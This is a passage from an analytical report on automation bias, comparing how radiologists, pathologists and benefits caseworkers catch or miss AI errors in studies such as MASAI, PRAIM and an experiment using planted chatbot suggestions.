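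Radiologists who revise a reading after seeing the AI output aren't always deferring to it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some residents said they changed the category because the AI drew their attention to something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When residents changed only how confident they felt, the usual reason was trust in the AI.

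### Missing what the software left unmarked

Following a false alarm is called a commission error. Overlooking a problem because the system didn't flag it is an omission error.

Parasuraman and Manzey explain both errors mainly through attention. They argue that people pay less attention to other information when an automated aid seems to be handling the task, and that this contributes to automation bias along with a faulty rule for making decisions. They found the bias in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams, and concluded that training or instructions could not prevent it.

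Researchers led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham tested this account by tracking the eyes of 10 readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026, *Automation bias in action*). The readers examined 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with commercial software from Lunit. The researchers had chosen the cases to include 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 healthy women for whom it raised false alarms.

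On the cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it, equivalent to finding about ten of the 14 cancers alone and five or six with the software. With AI, the readers also paused on fewer points in these images, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. This fits the attention account, but the difference is small compared with the fall in sensitivity. The readers may also have looked at some of the cancers and decided they were probably harmless because the software hadn't marked them.

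The false alarms had the opposite effect, raising median specificity on these cases from 21% without AI to 39% with it, although the readers still wrongly recalled most of the women. On one normal mammogram shown in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the 10 readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did with it. The software had put three marks on the images, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. These low scores may have reassured readers about areas they would otherwise have found suspicious.

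The results are harder to interpret because the round with AI always came second. Practice is unlikely to explain the lower sensitivity, since it normally improves performance. But if the readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, their sensitivity would have fallen and their specificity would have risen even without the software's influence. Some evidence against this comes from a passage of the paper quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), which says that the readers' eye movements changed only on cases where the software was wrong. That doesn't rule out the explanation, because readers can search an image in the same way and still become less willing to recall the woman.

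Readers can find more cancers overall with the software even if their sensitivity on unmarked cancers falls sharply. Suppose the software marks 80 of 100 cancers. If readers' sensitivity on the 20 unmarked cancers falls by 32 percentage points, they miss about six more of them. They still find more cancers overall if the marks raise their sensitivity on the 80 marked cancers by more than eight points.

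In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), another eye-tracking experiment, radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. The same shift of attention could explain both this gain and the losses in Taib and colleagues' experiment, since focusing on the area the AI marks would help radiologists find a cancer there but make them more likely to miss one elsewhere.

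Lowering the software's threshold to mark more cancers could also slow radiologists down. AuntMinnie reports that the median reading time in Taib and colleagues' experiment rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more.

### Rejecting correct findings

A Strasbourg study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), tested whether radiologists treat an AI's opinion differently from a colleague's. Four radiologists read the mammograms of 220 women, on which a first reader had drawn boxes around suspicious areas. The first reader was either one of five other radiologists or Breast-SlimView, a commercial AI product from the French company Hera-MI. The boxes looked the same either way, and the researchers revealed who had drawn them only half the time, at random. The four radiologists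 could accept or dismiss each box and add new ones. One author works for Hera-MI, which had an interest in the results.

The study counts each breast separately, which gives 1,760 double readings. Combining AI and human first readers, the published counts are:

| First reading | Number | Changed by the second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer | 52 | 20 corrected (38%) |
| False alarm | 394 | 193 corrected (49%) |
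| Cancer found | 316 | 13 made wrong (4%) |
| Healthy breast called normal | 998 | 55 made wrong (6%) |

The second readers corrected 213 of the 446 wrong first readings, a catch rate of 48%. They changed 68 of the 1,314 correct readings to wrong ones, a spoil rate of 5%.

The paper gives much lower correction rates, 13.6% when second readers didn't know who had made the first reading and 19.1% when they did. These can't be shares of the wrong first readings in the table. The paper's test statistic is consistent with 60 and 84 corrections out of 440 readings each, which suggests that the rates are shares of all readings, including those with nothing to correct. But the two rates average 16.4%, while the table's 213 corrections are 12.1% of 1,760 readings. The difference may come from counting women in one place and breasts in the other. The table also implies that the first and second readers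 agreed 84.0% of the time, while the text gives 86.6%. The catch and spoil rates depend on the published counts, so any errors in those counts would affect them.

The second readers handled the AI's opinions better than their colleagues'. When first readings were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reading came from the AI (odds ratio 2.14, 95% confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15). Sossavi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the correction of the AI's false alarms. The AI's mistakes may simply have been easier to recognise. For example, second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms on large benign calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses.

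The researchers randomised whether second readers were told the first reader's identity, so the effect of telling them is better evidence that attitudes mattered. The odds of a correct final decision were 1.42 times as high when the second reader knew the identity. The second readers had also seen a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes before they started, so some of their scepticism was justified.

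The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers, all of them found by the AI and none by a human first reader. If the AI read half the cases, its stated sensitivity of 83.6% implies that it found about 154 cancers and that second readers dismissed roughly 8% of them. The dismissed cancers had a median size of 11 mm and were mostly small masses or subtle differences between the breasts. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that the many false alarms may have tired readers, or that boxes of the wrong size failed to draw their attention. Radiologists in the German screening study by Eisemann and colleagues also rejected some correct alerts.

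First readers find far more cancers than they miss, so dismissing 4% of the cancers found can nearly cancel the benefit of catching 38% of those missed. If the second readers worked at the same rates on 10,000 breasts, 60 of them with cancer, they would catch about three cancers that the first reader had missed and dismiss about two that the first reader had found. Most of the benefit would come from reducing false alarms, since they would clear about 1,380 and add about 390.

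Greater scrutiny also didn't make up for the AI's lower accuracy. The second reading raised the share of breasts judged correctly from 74.0% to 80.8% when the AI read first, and from an average of 84.5% to 85.0% when a radiologist did.

### When the model is rarely wrong

A randomised trial with pathologists found very few cases in which the AI misled a pathologist. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, asked eight pathologists to diagnose 658 cases with and without a model's prediction. The two rounds were four weeks apart, and half the group, chosen at random, used the model in the first round. Accuracy was 83.2% without the model and 91.7% with it.

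The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings (15 cases read by eight pathologists). In 93 of those 120, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction, but in 81 of the 93 the same pathologist had also been wrong without the model. In the other 12, only 0.2% of all readings, the pathologist went from a right diagnosis without the model to a wrong one with it.

The 0.2% is low partly because the model rarely made mistakes and partly because its mistakes were on cases that pathologists found difficult. Unaided, the pathologists were right in at most 39 of the 120 readings of those cases. With the model's advice, they got 12 of those 39 wrong, or at least 31%. For comparison, the median sensitivities in Taib and colleagues' experiment imply that readers missed about 45% of the unmarked cancers they could find alone. Some of the pathologists' answers might have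 changed between rounds without any advice, so the model may not account for the whole 31%.

Rejecting correct predictions caused far more of the remaining errors in this trial than automation bias did. By the trial's counts, pathologists using the model gave 460 wrong diagnoses, and the model's prediction had been right in about 366 of those cases. If they had accepted every prediction, they would have made 120 errors. This doesn't show that the model could safely work alone, because the trial took place at one institution and the model may be less accurate elsewhere.

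The table compares these studies by catch rate (c) and spoil rate (s). The last column, s/(c + s), is the error rate above which review removes more errors than it adds.

| Reviewers | Error rate before review | Catch rate | Spoil rate | Review helps above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | 30% | 20% | 20% | 51% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | 30% | 46% | 18% | 28% |
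| Sossavi and colleagues, all second readers | 25% | 48% | 5% | 10% |
| Guo and colleagues, all pathologists | 2% | 22% | 7% | 25% |

Review reduced the number of errors in the Strasbourg study and barely reduced it among Dratsch and colleagues' very experienced radiologists. Reviewers might behave differently if the error rate changed. Still, the pathologists would have needed a much higher catch rate or a much lower spoil rate to improve on a model that was right 98% of the time.

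### When the right answer is disputed

Measuring how often reviewers catch AI errors requires knowing which outputs were wrong. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) tested how much this matters by scoring the same decisions against two sets of answers. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students looked for osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joints, in 50 knee X-rays. They had help from a deliberately imperfect model in one of two sessions. The students had no medical training, so the study doesn't show how often radiologists make such mistakes.

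The X-rays came from a public collection that already had labels. A radiologist and two trainees regraded the 50 images and judged 23 to be indeterminate. Under the original labels, students wrongly agreed with the model in 15.6% of decisions. Leaving out the indeterminate images reduced this measure of over-reliance to 11.4%, and using the new grades for the other 27 reduced it to 7.8%. All three rates were calculated from the same student decisions.

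The new grades may not be more accurate than the old ones. The three graders often disagreed before they discussed the images, with a kappa of only 0.18 on the full scale (0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Choosing a BI-RADS category also involves judgement, so similar doubts could affect Dratsch and colleagues' results. Taib's and Sossavi's teams could determine more reliably whether a woman had cancer, because both used laboratory tests of tissue or several years of follow-up.

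### How test conditions could affect the results

Taib and colleagues used 60 cases, 40 of them with cancer, and Sossavi and colleagues used 220 women, 85 of them with cancer. At screening, fewer than one in 100 women have cancer. Readers who expect to find cancer probably search harder and recall more women. That would help them find unmarked cancers, so the experiments could understate omission errors in routine work. It could also make them more willing to accept false alarms, which would overstate commission errors. Sossavi and colleagues warn that their correction rates may not apply to ordinary screening. Their comparison of AI and human first readings is more reliable because both had the same mix of cases.

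Small numbers of readers or cases make estimates less certain but don't bias them in a particular direction. Dratsch and colleagues had only five very experienced radiologists, and in Taib and colleagues' experiment a single cancer could change a reader's sensitivity on unmarked cancers by seven percentage points. Collecting many readings from a few people doesn't solve the problem. Guo and colleagues' catch rate, for instance, is based on eight pathologists and the equivalent of 15 cases. The published research as a whole could be biased upward if small studies with dramatic results are more likely to be published.

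Participants in experiments know that a missed cancer won't harm anyone, so they may take less care and accept the AI's answer more readily than they would at work. That would make automation bias look worse than it is. But people who know that researchers are recording their decisions, or even their eye movements, may be unusually careful. They also have fewer interruptions than in a busy hospital. Both would make the experiments understate the bias.

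Dratsch and colleagues used a simulated system to generate wrong suggestions. Real models may fail more often on difficult images, which radiologists are also more likely to misread without help. An error planted on a clear image can therefore reduce accuracy more than a typical real error, although a careful reader should also find it easier to catch. Taib, Sossavi and Guo avoided this problem by using real models, but Taib's team selected cases because the software got them wrong.

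The number of errors also matters. The software was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases in Taib and colleagues' study, and a reader who keeps seeing mistakes has good reason for suspicion. Radiologists may follow a system more readily after it has been right almost every time for months. In an editorial quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced colleagues who are used to good AI performance could overlook a change after a software update. But mistakes make readers suspicious only if they recognise them, and the radiologists in Sossavi and colleagues' study received no feedback on their own mistakes.

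## What screening programmes show about who catches whose errors

Experiments with selected images can isolate how a radiologist responds to a wrong mark by the software. Screening programmes record what happens in routine work, but their results are harder to interpret because radiologists and software both make mistakes and either can correct the other.

### Human errors without AI

In Norway's screening programme, two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious). If either gives a score of 2 or higher, they decide together whether to recall the woman, consulting a third radiologist if they can't agree. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, analysed the records of 487,118 women who attended between 2006 and 2017.

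Screening found 3,024 cancers, and for 697 of them (23%) one of the two radiologists had scored the examination as normal. That is 697 misses in 6,048 readings, or about 11.5%. The true miss rate must be higher, since this count leaves out cancers that both radiologists missed.

Double reading corrects a miss only if the two radiologists settle their disagreement correctly. Readers disagreed about 35,818 women and recalled about a quarter of them. Among the 27,008 they didn't recall, doctors diagnosed 340 cancers within about two years, 97 between screenings (interval cancers) and 243 at the next screening. If all 340 were already visible, the readers caught 67% of the cancers they had disagreed about (697 of 1,037) through discussion. If only the 97 interval cancers were visible, they caught 88%. The true figure could be higher still, because some of the cancers may not have been present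 yet, and others may have been in a different part of the breast from the one that worried the first reader.

A dismissed suspicion was still a sign of higher risk. Women whose cases the radiologists discussed and dismissed had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer, and 2.8 times the odds of a cancer found at the next screening, compared with women whom both readers had called normal. But recalling all 27,008 women would have meant about 79 recalls for each of the 340 cancers, and some of those cancers would have been too small to find.

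Discussion can't help when neither reader suspects anything. Both radiologists had called the examination normal in 735 of the 911 interval cancers (81%).

A smaller Swiss study suggests that when screening misses a cancer, radiologists have often already noticed something suspicious. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, studied 119 interval cancers from a programme that usually sends about 10% of examinations to a consensus conference. Radiologists had discussed 31 of the 119 (26%) at such a conference and ordered further tests for 16 women, without finding cancer.

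Three radiologists then reviewed the old mammograms, mixed with 90 normal ones, and judged that 37 of the 119 called for further tests. The programme's own radiologists had already discussed 23 of those 37. So in most of the apparent misses, someone had noticed something at the time, but the conference or follow-up tests had cleared the woman.

The Swiss programme has since added AI as a third reader. Any examination that the software scores at 55 or more out of 100 goes to the conference. When Subelack and colleagues ran the software on the old mammograms, 27 of the 119 reached that score. According to the paper's table, radiologists had already discussed 15 of them, so the software would have sent 12 more to the conference (the paper's text gives a slightly higher figure). On seven of those 12, the three reviewing radiologists had seen no reason for further tests even on a second look,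 so a conference might well have dismissed the software's warning.

### Computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks mammograms, came into wide use in the United States long before the current AI products. It was expected to help radiologists find cancers they had overlooked. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, cite a study by Fenton and colleagues of what happened after clinics adopted CAD. Detection of in situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the ducts or lobules where they began, rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms, but the increase was not statistically significant. Detection of invasive cancers did not rise. Other research linked CAD to more false alarms and higher costs.

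A large American study by Lehman and colleagues in 2015 also found that CAD did not make radiologists more accurate. CAD could mark cancers correctly in laboratory tests but did not improve screening, because radiologists still had to pick out the useful marks from many false ones. Newer AI products are more accurate, but they also need testing in a working programme.

### The Swedish trial

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening, in which only examinations the AI scored 10 had two readers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts from the screening itself, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers over the next two years.

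| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists in the AI group made 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with the same specificity.

Radiologists in the trial could see the software's risk score from the start, although they were supposed to read the images before turning on its marks. Lång and colleagues explain that they designed the procedure to take advantage of the bias that AI introduces. They expected a low score to make radiologists less willing to recall a healthy woman, and a high score to make them less likely to overlook a cancer. The same bias could lead radiologists to miss a cancer that has a low score.

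In an interim analysis of about 40,000 women in the AI group, single readers still found 36 cancers among examinations scored 1 to 9, but only six of these were among the 30,464 examinations scored 1 to 7. Symptoms rather than the images may have prompted some of the recalls that led to these diagnoses, since about a quarter of the women recalled after a single reading had reported a symptom, such as a lump.

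Those 36 cancers made up 14.8% of the cancers that screening found in the AI group. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* gives a rough comparison from Norway, where the same version of the software would have scored 12.9% of screen-detected cancers below 10. The shares are similar, so there is no sign that single readers in Sweden missed an unusual number of low-scoring cancers. But the two programmes differ, and the comparison might not reveal a moderate number of missed cancers.

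### What non-inferiority establishes

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. It was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, after weighing a possible loss of detection against the reduction in radiologists' work.

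Gommers and colleagues report a ratio of 0.88 between the two rates, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so AI-supported screening narrowly met the test. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The data are compatible with a range from about six fewer interval cancers per 10,000 women to about three more.

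Lund University announced the result under the heading "Fewer missed cancer cases" and reported 12% fewer interval cancers. That is accurate for the women in the trial, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, calls the reduction nonsignificant.

The trial's gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mainly from finding more cancers at screening. Radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group, while 11 fewer women in that group had an interval cancer. Most of the additional cancers therefore probably would not have been diagnosed within two years if screening had missed them. In the control group, similar cancers may turn up at the next screening or later, and some may never cause trouble.

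The types of cancer found are some evidence that the extra findings matter. Radiologists found 270 invasive cancers in the AI group and 217 in the control group, and most of the additional ones were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. They also found more in situ cancers in the AI group, 68 compared with 45, but no increase in those of the lowest grade, which are the least likely to become dangerous.

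### Cancers flagged and then dismissed

The interval cancer rate doesn't separate the software's errors from the radiologists'. A cancer that the software never flagged counts the same as one that it flagged and a radiologist dismissed, though only the second would be a case of under-reliance.

Radiologists in MASAI often overruled the software. The protocol required them to recall every woman whose score was in the highest 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the interim analysis, the software put 490 examinations in this category. The radiologists recalled 189 of the women, of whom 136 had cancer, and did not recall the other 301. Most of the decisions not to recall were probably right, but even a few undetected cancers among the 301 would account for a noticeable share of the 82 interval cancers in the full trial.

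The Norwegian data allow a rough guess at how many of MASAI's 82 interval cancers had high scores. In those data, the software version used in MASAI gave 45% of interval cancers a score of 10, and the same share in MASAI would be about 37. The actual number is probably lower, because radiologists in MASAI could see the scores and so should have recalled some women whose cancers would otherwise have appeared between screenings.

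The software can also give a high score without marking the cancer. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* describes 46 interval cancers from screening with tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles to show the breast in layers. The software marked the cancer site in 16 cases and the wrong place in 11. A radiologist who dismisses a mark on harmless tissue is right about the mark, even if there is a cancer elsewhere in the breast.

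Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, said in January 2026 that the team was reviewing the interval cancers to determine which ones radiologists had missed and whether they were visible in retrospect, according to Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

### The German study

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, shows in more detail who corrected whom, because Vara's AI software recorded what radiologists did after each alert. The study covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the software, and neither radiologist used it for the other 201,079.

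After statistical adjustment, radiologists in the AI group found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000, compared with 38.3, a difference that was not statistically significant.

PRAIM was an observational study, so these results depend on the adjustment. Radiologists chose which examinations to read with Vara's software, and some used it for those tagged "normal" before switching to another program for the rest. One reason was that Vara's software at first lacked a tool for enlarging all four images together, which helps with suspicious cases. As a result, the control group had a disproportionately high share of women with cancer.

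The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. They gave most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group, judging by which radiologists read them and how the software had tagged them. Before this adjustment, the AI group's detection rate was about 8% higher and its recall rate was 16% higher. Afterwards, the increase in detection was more than twice as large, and the AI group's recall rate was slightly lower than the other group's. Several other methods gave similar results, and a placebo analysis, which should have found no effect, found almost none. Still, a randomised trial would not have needed such a large correction. Some of the paper's authors are affiliated with Vara, which sells the software.

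### Who caught whose errors

The software triggered an alert on 3,959 examinations in the AI group. For 2,233 of them, it showed the alert to the radiologist, who had already called the examination normal. The table compares those alerts with the examinations that the software tagged "normal".

| AI group | Alert after a normal reading | Tagged "normal" by the software |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 2,233 | 154,891 |
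| Sent to a consensus conference | 1,077 | 8,032 |
| Women recalled | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |

The first column shows the 204 cancers that the AI caught and people missed, and the second shows the 20 that people caught and the AI missed.

Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would have missed the 204 cancers without the alerts. Some might have been found anyway, because the other radiologist could have suspected them, as happened with nearly a quarter of the cancers in Norway. The 204 cancers equal 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the adjusted gain of 1.0 (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7). That fits the claim that screening would otherwise have missed most of them, but the gain is too uncertain to confirm it.

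Finding an additional cancer also doesn't always help the woman. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were in situ, a higher share than in the study as a whole. After adjustment, detection of in situ cancers rose by 68%, while detection of invasive cancers rose by 8%, an increase that could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues say they need two to three years of follow-up to learn how much earlier detection reduces interval cancers and how much of it is overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

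The 20 cancers don't give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many other cancers were among the 154,891 examinations. Radiologists caught half of the software's misses if there were 20 others, and a tenth if there were 180. The spoil rate is easier to estimate. Radiologists recalled 1,885 women whose examinations the software had tagged "normal" and found no cancer, so they turned a correct result into an unnecessary recall about 1.2% of the time. Most of these women didn't need a biopsy.

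The control group provides a rough baseline for what radiologists find without seeing the tag. The software also analysed the control group's examinations and would have tagged 107,164 of them "normal". Radiologists found 25 cancers among those 107,164, or 0.23 per 1,000, compared with 0.13 per 1,000 in the AI group. At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20.

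This could be automation bias. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those without a tag or an alert, so they may have looked less carefully. But they recalled a slightly larger share of women with "normal" tags than the control group did (1.2% against 1.1%), which doesn't fit with the tag making them reluctant to act. The numbers of cancers are small, and the radiologists chose which examinations to read with the software, which could also explain the difference.

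### The rejected alerts

Radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, or 52%. Each rejection either correctly dismissed a false alarm or passed up a second chance to find a cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say it is unknown which was more common and leave the question to follow-up.

How well the alerts worked depends heavily on how many of the rejected ones pointed to a cancer. If 1% did, radiologists dismissed about 12 cancers and accepted the alerts for 204, or 94% of the cancers the alerts had flagged. If 5% did, they dismissed about 58 and accepted 78%. Of the accepted alerts, 19% led to a cancer diagnosis. The share among the rejected ones is probably lower, since radiologists presumably accepted the most convincing alerts.

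The consensus conference also cleared 536 of the 1,077 women whose alerts a radiologist had accepted. Of the 541 it recalled, 38% had cancer, compared with about 15% of all the women recalled in the study. The conference was therefore good at removing false alarms, but the Norwegian results suggest that it may also have cleared a few women with cancer. Follow-up would have to include the 536 women it cleared and the 1,156 whose alerts a radiologist rejected.

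### If nobody had read the "normal" examinations

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if every examination tagged "normal" had received a normal result without a radiologist looking at it. This would have reduced the reading work by 56.7%. The detection rate would have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, instead of 17.6% higher, and the recall rate would have been 15.0% lower, instead of 2.5% lower.

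Both changes follow from the counts in the table. Without human readers, the programme would have missed the 20 cancers and avoided 1,905 recalls. That is about 95 recalls for each cancer, while the alerts led to fewer than three for each cancer found. On these figures, reading the "normal" examinations was an inefficient way to find cancer, though it may have been worthwhile for the 20 women whose cancers it found.

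The calculation can only subtract cancers that people found. It can't count those that radiologists missed in examinations tagged "normal", which would be missed either way. It also assumes that radiologists would have read the remaining examinations as they did. In practice, a higher share of those examinations would have contained cancers, which could have made the radiologists more suspicious.

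### What a better result says about the reviewer

In both studies, programmes that used AI found more cancers with little or no increase in recalls. This is good evidence that AI helps radiologists but much weaker evidence that radiologists catch the AI's errors. Neither study had a group in which the software worked alone, so neither measured what the radiologists added to it.

The radiologists' contribution is clearest in how they handled high scores. In MASAI's interim analysis, 2,875 women had a score of 10, and radiologists recalled 416 of them and found cancer in 208. A programme that recalled everyone with that score would have found at least as many cancers, but it would have recalled more than three times as many women as MASAI's AI group did in total. This comparison slightly overstates the radiologists' contribution, because the developers meant a score of 10 to prompt a second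 reading, not a recall. But the radiologists still screened out most of the healthy women whom the software ranked as suspicious.

There is far less evidence about cancers that the software missed. Radiologists found some of them in both studies. But if the "normal" tags in PRAIM did lead radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the 204 found after alerts would far outnumber them. The overall detection rate would then rise even though radiologists were catching fewer of the software's misses.

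Differences between programmes also make it harder to judge radiologists from a single result. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, found that the recall rate fell by 20% in a Danish programme that used AI and rose by 13% in a Spanish one. The review attributes such differences to where programmes set the threshold and how they settle disagreements, rather than to the algorithm. Radiologists of equal skill could therefore seem more or less careful depending on which programme they work in.

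The effect of AI support also depends on test conditions. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes an experiment in which half of the women had cancer and AI support lowered radiologists' sensitivity from 84% to 78%, whereas sensitivity was higher with AI in MASAI. Readers in the experiment flagged 59% of examinations without AI, so they had more room to become less suspicious than readers in MASAI.

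MASAI's radiologists all worked at one centre in southern Sweden, and 14 of the 16 in the interim analysis had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. Lång and colleagues warn that proof of safety could lead radiologists to rely on AI too much over time. PRAIM's data come from a period when many radiologists were still learning to use the software, so their habits may have changed since.

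The MASAI team can measure the radiologists' own contribution more directly. Lång told Allegretto that the researchers were running the same software on the control group's examinations, which radiologists had read without scores. They can then check whether seeing the scores changed how often radiologists missed cancers with high scores or recalled healthy women with low ones.

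## Whether service staff notice wrong AI answers

A service worker who checks an AI-drafted reply can stop a wrong answer from reaching the customer only by noticing the error and rejecting the draft. Researchers can measure how often this happens by planting errors in the drafts.

### An experiment with benefits caseworkers

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles. Caseworkers help people apply for public benefits such as food aid through SNAP. A client who gets a wrong answer from a caseworker may never apply, even though caseworkers don't decide who qualifies.

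Between May and July 2025, each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Each question had four or five options and one correct answer. The researchers meant the test to be difficult, so they based the questions on common mistakes by the government staff who process SNAP cases.

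The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to answer without help and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. They had generated the suggestions beforehand with OpenAI models and picked the most plausible wrong ones. They set each chatbot's accuracy at one of ten levels from 53% to 100% by choosing which questions came with a wrong suggestion. The table groups these levels as the paper does. The average accuracy of the suggestions is calculated from the number of caseworkers at each level.

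| Chatbot | Caseworkers | Suggestions correct | Caseworkers' answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | – | 49% |
| Low accuracy (53–73%) | 26 | 63% | 57% |
| Medium accuracy (80–93%) | 17 | 87% | 73% |
| High accuracy (96–100%) | 51 | 98% | 76% |

The most accurate chatbots raised caseworkers' scores by 27 percentage points, and the least accurate raised them by 8. But all three groups of caseworkers scored lower than the suggestions they saw, so their changes to the suggestions made the answers worse on average.

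Caseworkers also gained less and less as the suggestions got better. Between the medium and high groups, the suggestions improved by 11 points, but the caseworkers improved by only three. Gosciak and colleagues call this levelling off the "AI underreliance plateau".

The medium group is the most realistic. A chatbot that the company Nava built for caseworkers in Los Angeles inspired the study. It answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly, and 76% of the open-ended versions. One of the paper's authors works for Nava.

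### How often caseworkers caught wrong suggestions

Only 35 of the study's questions ever appeared with a wrong suggestion. The next table compares caseworkers' accuracy on those 35 under all three conditions.

| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 18.5% |

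The last column is the catch rate. When the chatbot's suggestion was right, caseworkers chose a different option 27% of the time. Any other option was wrong, so the spoil rate is also 27%. At these rates, caseworkers would remove more errors than they added only if the chatbot were wrong more than 59% of the time.

Caseworkers caught few wrong answers on hard questions mostly because they didn't know the right ones. They got only 22% of those questions right by themselves. The easy questions are better evidence of automation bias as defined for radiologists, because most caseworkers could answer them unaided. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy on these questions from 75% to 30%, a fall of about 60% rather than the roughly two-thirds reported in the paper.

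The size of that fall is uncertain because it is based on only four questions. The researchers also classed questions as easy or hard by how well the unaided group did on them, so some may count as easy partly because that group was lucky. This would exaggerate the damage from wrong suggestions.

Caseworkers with suggestions took a median of about 37 seconds per question, compared with 38 seconds for those without. Those with suggestions had more to read in almost the same time, which may have left them less time to work out an answer themselves.

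### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

The caseworkers seem to have trusted the chatbot both too much and too little. They accepted wrong answers to easy questions, yet those whose chatbot was always right answered only 65% of hard questions correctly. An inability to tell good suggestions from bad ones could explain both results.

Suppose caseworkers adopt 55% of suggestions, whether right or wrong, and otherwise answer as they would have done alone. If u is their unaided accuracy, their expected scores are:

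Accuracy with a right suggestion = 0.55 + 0.45u

Accuracy with a wrong suggestion = 0.45u

The table compares these predictions with the experiment's results.

| Questions | Right suggestion: predicted | Right suggestion: actual | Wrong suggestion: predicted | Wrong suggestion: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 89% | 85% | 34% | 30% |
| Medium | 79% | 79% | 24% | 22% |
| Hard | 65% | 68% | 10% | 13% |

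The predictions are within about four points of every result, although they assume that caseworkers cannot judge the suggestions. Caseworkers who ignore the chatbot 45% of the time lose little on easy questions, where they usually know the answer, but a lot on hard ones. Following it the other 55% of the time does the most damage when the chatbot is wrong about something they know.

This calculation is not in the paper, and a good fit doesn't prove that caseworkers made decisions this way. The 55% could also be an average of people who followed nearly every suggestion and people who followed few. Still, some of the paper's other results support the calculation. Caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04). How often they agreed with it also didn't vary significantly with its quality, but those who had agreed more often earlier in the test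 were more likely to agree again.

Gosciak and colleagues say caseworkers rejected correct suggestions because they lacked trust in the chatbot. More trust alone would lead them to reject fewer correct suggestions but accept more wrong ones. If caseworkers in the calculation adopted 80% of suggestions, they would answer 84% of hard questions correctly when the chatbot was right, but would answer only 15% of easy questions correctly when it was wrong.

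To reduce both kinds of error, caseworkers need some way to check a suggestion. Those in the experiment had none, because the suggestions didn't quote the rules and the researchers had asked participants not to use Google or other tools. The law students who reviewed debt collection cases could check the case file and the cited passages, and they caught most of their assistant's mistakes. Gosciak and colleagues are now testing whether citations help caseworkers too.

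### How far benefits advice resembles commercial support

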